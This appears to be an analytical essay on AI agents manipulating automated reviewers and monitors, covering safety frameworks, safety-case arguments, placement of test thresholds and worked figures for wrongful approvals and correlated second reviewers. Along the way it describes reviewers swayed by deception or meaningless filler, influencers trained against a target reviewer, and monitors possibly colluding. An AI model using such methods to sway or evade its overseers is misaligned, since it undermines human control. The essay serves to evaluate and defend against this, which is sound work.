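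Developers can use the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires them to assess harmful manipulation, but defines it as distorting human behaviour or beliefs. Its definition of loss of control includes deception, which could cover deceiving a reviewer. The code also lists colluding with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider when they look for risks. This is closer to the subject than anything in the three companies' current thresholds, but it describes a tendency and sets no level of ability.

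Several frameworks therefore at least partly cover an agent that sways its own overseer, but they mostly don't cover one that sways other people's agents for its owner's benefit.

### A safety case for a machine target

Dassanayake and colleagues' safety case for manipulation, written for a company whose own AI system might manipulate its employees, shows what evidence a developer would need. The developer can make the inability or trustworthiness arguments described earlier, or a third kind, a control argument that safeguards would stop the system.

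#### Inability

As an example of a standard for inability, they suggest 99% confidence that the system succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts at each task. If it never succeeds in n independent attempts, the developer needs n to be large enough that a system with a success rate of 0.1% would probably have succeeded by then:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ 4,603

Recruiting people for 4,603 conversations per task would be slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically blackmail them. Automated reviewers avoid both problems, and Smith and colleagues ran more than ten times that many conversations in a single study.

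When an experiment uses stand-ins for employees, Dassanayake and colleagues require evidence that the stand-ins are at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible employee. A company can test its actual reviewer instead of a stand-in, but it still has to find the conditions under which that reviewer is easiest to manipulate. Qwen, for instance, was much easier to sway when it couldn't see its earlier answer, so the company should also test the reviewer without its earlier notes.

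An influencer can also practise an argument thousands of times on a copy of a freely downloadable AI reviewer, which it could not do with a human employee without arousing suspicion. If an untrained influencer fails to manipulate the reviewer, that is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability. METR evaluates AI models, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do, among the features that developers' policies share. Here, elicitation would involve removing the influencer's refusals and training it against the target.

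Developers can also argue indirectly that a system can't manipulate others, by showing that it lacks something manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues list situational awareness, strategic planning and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want) as requirements. This argument is less convincing when the target is another AI system. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, meaningless filler swayed models almost as well as real reasoning did, and producing filler doesn't require theory of mind.

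#### Control and trustworthiness

To make a control argument, testers build an influencer at least as capable as the real system and use it to attack the safeguards. Some of the safeguards that Dassanayake and colleagues propose for employees would work differently for AI systems.

A company can protect a reviewer by paraphrasing the influencer's messages, which keeps their content but removes manipulative wording. Cai and colleagues found that plain justifications swayed judges as much as persuasive ones did, so paraphrasing would probably do little for a reviewer with the same weakness. Having a second system question the influencer and make it support its claims should work better, because this resembles the independent critics that helped some judges. The company can also limit what a fooled reviewer can approve, just as it would limit one employee's access.

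Monitoring is harder to rely on because the monitor is usually another AI system. The influencer may be able to sway the monitor too, and Dassanayake and colleagues warn that the two might collude. When the target is an AI system, a control argument therefore has to cover every model that can stop the work.

Trustworthiness arguments are currently the weakest of the three. Dassanayake and colleagues consider the available evidence insufficient for highly capable models, partly because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the company's unreleased models as misaligned to various degrees. A developer that describes its models this way can't argue that they are safe because they are trustworthy.

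### Four places to put the requirement

#### A separate threshold

A separate threshold for influence on other AI systems would cover harms that the present categories miss, such as cartels between sellers' agents and deals that leave the other agent's owner worse off. It would also make someone at each company responsible for testing every new model for the ability. A test is easy to drop when no threshold depends on it, as OpenAI's experience with MakeMePay suggests.

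The main objection to a threshold is that nobody has shown that manipulating other AI systems is a single general ability. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, deception worked very well on some reviewers and hardly at all on others, so a developer could make the same model pass or fail by choosing the target. It is also unclear what severe harm the threshold would guard against. OpenAI's governance framework addresses incidents on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than an agent causes by overpaying for a desk.

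A developer could reduce the first problem by testing every model against the same varied panel of targets and reporting the worst results along with the average. The threshold would still depend on which targets were on the panel, and the developer would need to replace them regularly as targets improved.

#### Part of a loss-of-control threshold

The most dangerous way an AI system could use this ability is probably to influence the systems that oversee it. Google, OpenAI and Meta already have risk levels for systems that evade oversight, along with staff and procedures to respond. They could add a test in which the model argues openly with its reviewer, so that being bad at hiding things is no longer enough for a model to pass.

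Placing the new test under loss of control would leave out agents that cause harm while doing exactly what their owners want, such as a sales agent that lies to buyers' agents. The loss-of-control levels are also still changing. OpenAI calls most of its tiers exploratory, and Meta describes its threat modelling in this area as nascent.

That objection is weaker than the one against a separate threshold. Developers can add a test to an unfinished category without first agreeing on what general influence is, and they can start with the reviewers they already use.

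#### A test of each deployment

A company could instead test each system before using it, with the actual influencer, target, instructions and tools. The best argument for this is that results differ greatly between influencer-target pairs, so an average over other people's models is weak evidence about a particular reviewer.

It works poorly when the company doesn't know whom its agent will meet. An assistant that buys things online may face sellers' agents from hundreds of firms, and those firms can change models overnight. Even within one company, ten influencers, ten reviewers and five kinds of work make 500 combinations, or 100,000 runs at 200 runs each. A small firm may also have no trained influencer to test with, so the model's developer would have to provide one or do the testing itself.

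#### A robustness requirement on the target

The target could also be required to make sound decisions whatever the other agent says. Laustsen and colleagues found that models differed more as targets than as influencers. The company at risk also controls its own reviewer, but it can't control an outsider's agent or stop someone from training an open model to lie. A robust target would help against influencers that no developer has tested.

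A reviewer could comply by rejecting everything, so the rule also needs a limit on how much sound work the reviewer rejects. A reviewer that resists today's influencers may not resist next year's. Resistance also varies by task, so the requirement would have to apply to each task separately.

These options suit different parties. A developer can test for influence on overseers as part of its loss-of-control assessment, before it knows who will use the model. Whoever deploys a reviewer is better placed to test that reviewer with the actual model it will review, and to hold it to limits on both kinds of error. Developers are in both positions when they use automated reviewers on their own models. A separate threshold would make more sense once researchers can show that a model's score against one set of targets predicts its score against another.

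### A worked threshold

Suppose a company's agents send 1,000 requests a week to an automated reviewer, and 20 of those requests are bad. Without influence from the agents, the reviewer approves 5% of the bad requests, or one a week. If the agents can raise that rate to 36%, it approves about seven a week.

The change would be easy to overlook because wrongful approvals rise only from 0.1% to 0.7% of all requests, which barely affects the reviewer's overall accuracy. Over a year, though, wrongful approvals rise from 52 to about 374.

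Not every bad request will come with an attempt at influence. If a share *a* of them do, the expected number is:

wrongful approvals per week = 20 × [(1 − a) × 0.05 + a × 0.36]

If a quarter do, the reviewer approves about 2.6 bad requests a week. Capability determines the 36% figure, and propensity determines *a*. Evidence about propensity is hard to trust, so a careful company would set *a* to 1 until it had a good reason to lower it.

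The company also needs a limit on wrongful approvals. Suppose its staff can find and undo two a week, which is 10% of the bad requests. If the reviewer might wrongly approve more than that, a person has to approve any request that involves payments or passwords.

#### Acting on the upper end

A test only estimates the approval rate, and the estimate from a small test can be far off. The company should therefore compare its limit with the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The table uses Wilson intervals, a standard method that still works when the rate is close to zero.

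| Bad requests approved under influence | Best estimate per week | Upper end per week | Above the limit of two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 | 3.2 | Possibly, so act |
| 6 of 100 | 1.2 | 2.5 | Possibly, so act |
| 60 of 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Probably not |
| 36 of 100 | 7.2 | 9.2 | Almost certainly, so act |

A rule based on the best estimate would clear the reviewer after 20 runs without a mistake, even though the reviewer could be making more than three wrongful approvals a week. It would also treat 6 out of 100 and 60 out of 1,000 the same. Using the upper end of the estimate's range gives the company a reason to test more, because a larger test is the only way to clear a reviewer that is good enough.

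Developers already follow a similar principle in other areas. OpenAI, for example, has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The drawback of using the upper end is that people will sometimes have to check a reviewer's work unnecessarily.

The interval covers only chance variation between runs, not the effect of training the influencer further or updating the reviewer. OpenAI treats a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on them, and the same caution applies here. The company could run the test with a trained influencer, use the result for the worst pair of influencer and reviewer it expects to meet, and repeat the test whenever either model changes.

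#### Why checking afterwards is slow

The company might prefer to skip the test and watch for problems while the reviewer is in use, as OpenAI proposes for the manipulation of people. Suppose the reviewer approves all 980 good requests and seven bad ones, and staff check 50 approvals chosen at random each week. The chance that they see none of the bad ones is about (1 − 50/987)⁷, or 70%, so in most weeks they would find nothing wrong even if they recognised every bad request they saw.

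Checking the riskiest approvals instead of random ones would improve those odds. Monitoring can also pick up kinds of influence that no test included, but by the time it finds a pattern, the reviewer may have approved dozens of bad requests, which may be tolerable for expense claims but not for backdoors.

#### A second reviewer

Another safeguard is to require approval from two reviewers. If each approves 36% of the bad requests and their mistakes are independent, both will approve 0.36 × 0.36, or 13%. That would cut the number of bad requests approved each week from 7.2 to 2.6.

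Two copies of the same model are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because an argument that convinces one will probably convince the other. Suppose seven of the 20 bad requests come with an argument that works on this model 90% of the time, and the other 13 come with one that works 7% of the time. A single reviewer still approves about 36% overall. But two copies both approve:

7 × 0.9² + 13 × 0.07² ≈ 5.7 requests a week

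The second copy prevents only about 1.5 wrongful approvals a week, not the 4.6 that simple multiplication suggests. More generally, if each reviewer approves a share p of the bad requests and the correlation between their decisions is r:

share that both approve = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The correlation is 0 for independent reviewers and about 0.68 for the copies in this example. At 1, the second reviewer adds nothing. The company can measure the correlation by sending both reviewers the same bad requests with the same arguments.

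Using a different model as the second reviewer may help more. In the data-protection review, deception worked well on Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so adding Claude to either of the others would probably have stopped many of the bad proposals. It would have helped less in the code review, where deception worked on all three. The second reviewer should also decide without seeing the first one's verdict, which could sway it as much as the influencer does.

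Checks that don't depend on the influencer's argument should be even more independent. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that monitors the company's own models with probes of their internal signals, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and human responders. A justification that convinces the reviewer might not affect a probe, although probes can also be wrong.

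Every extra check also rejects some good work. If each of two independent reviewers turns away 8% of the 980 good requests, requiring both to approve raises wrongful rejections from about 78 a week to about 151. Two copies of one model would wrongly reject fewer, for the same reason that they stop fewer bad requests.
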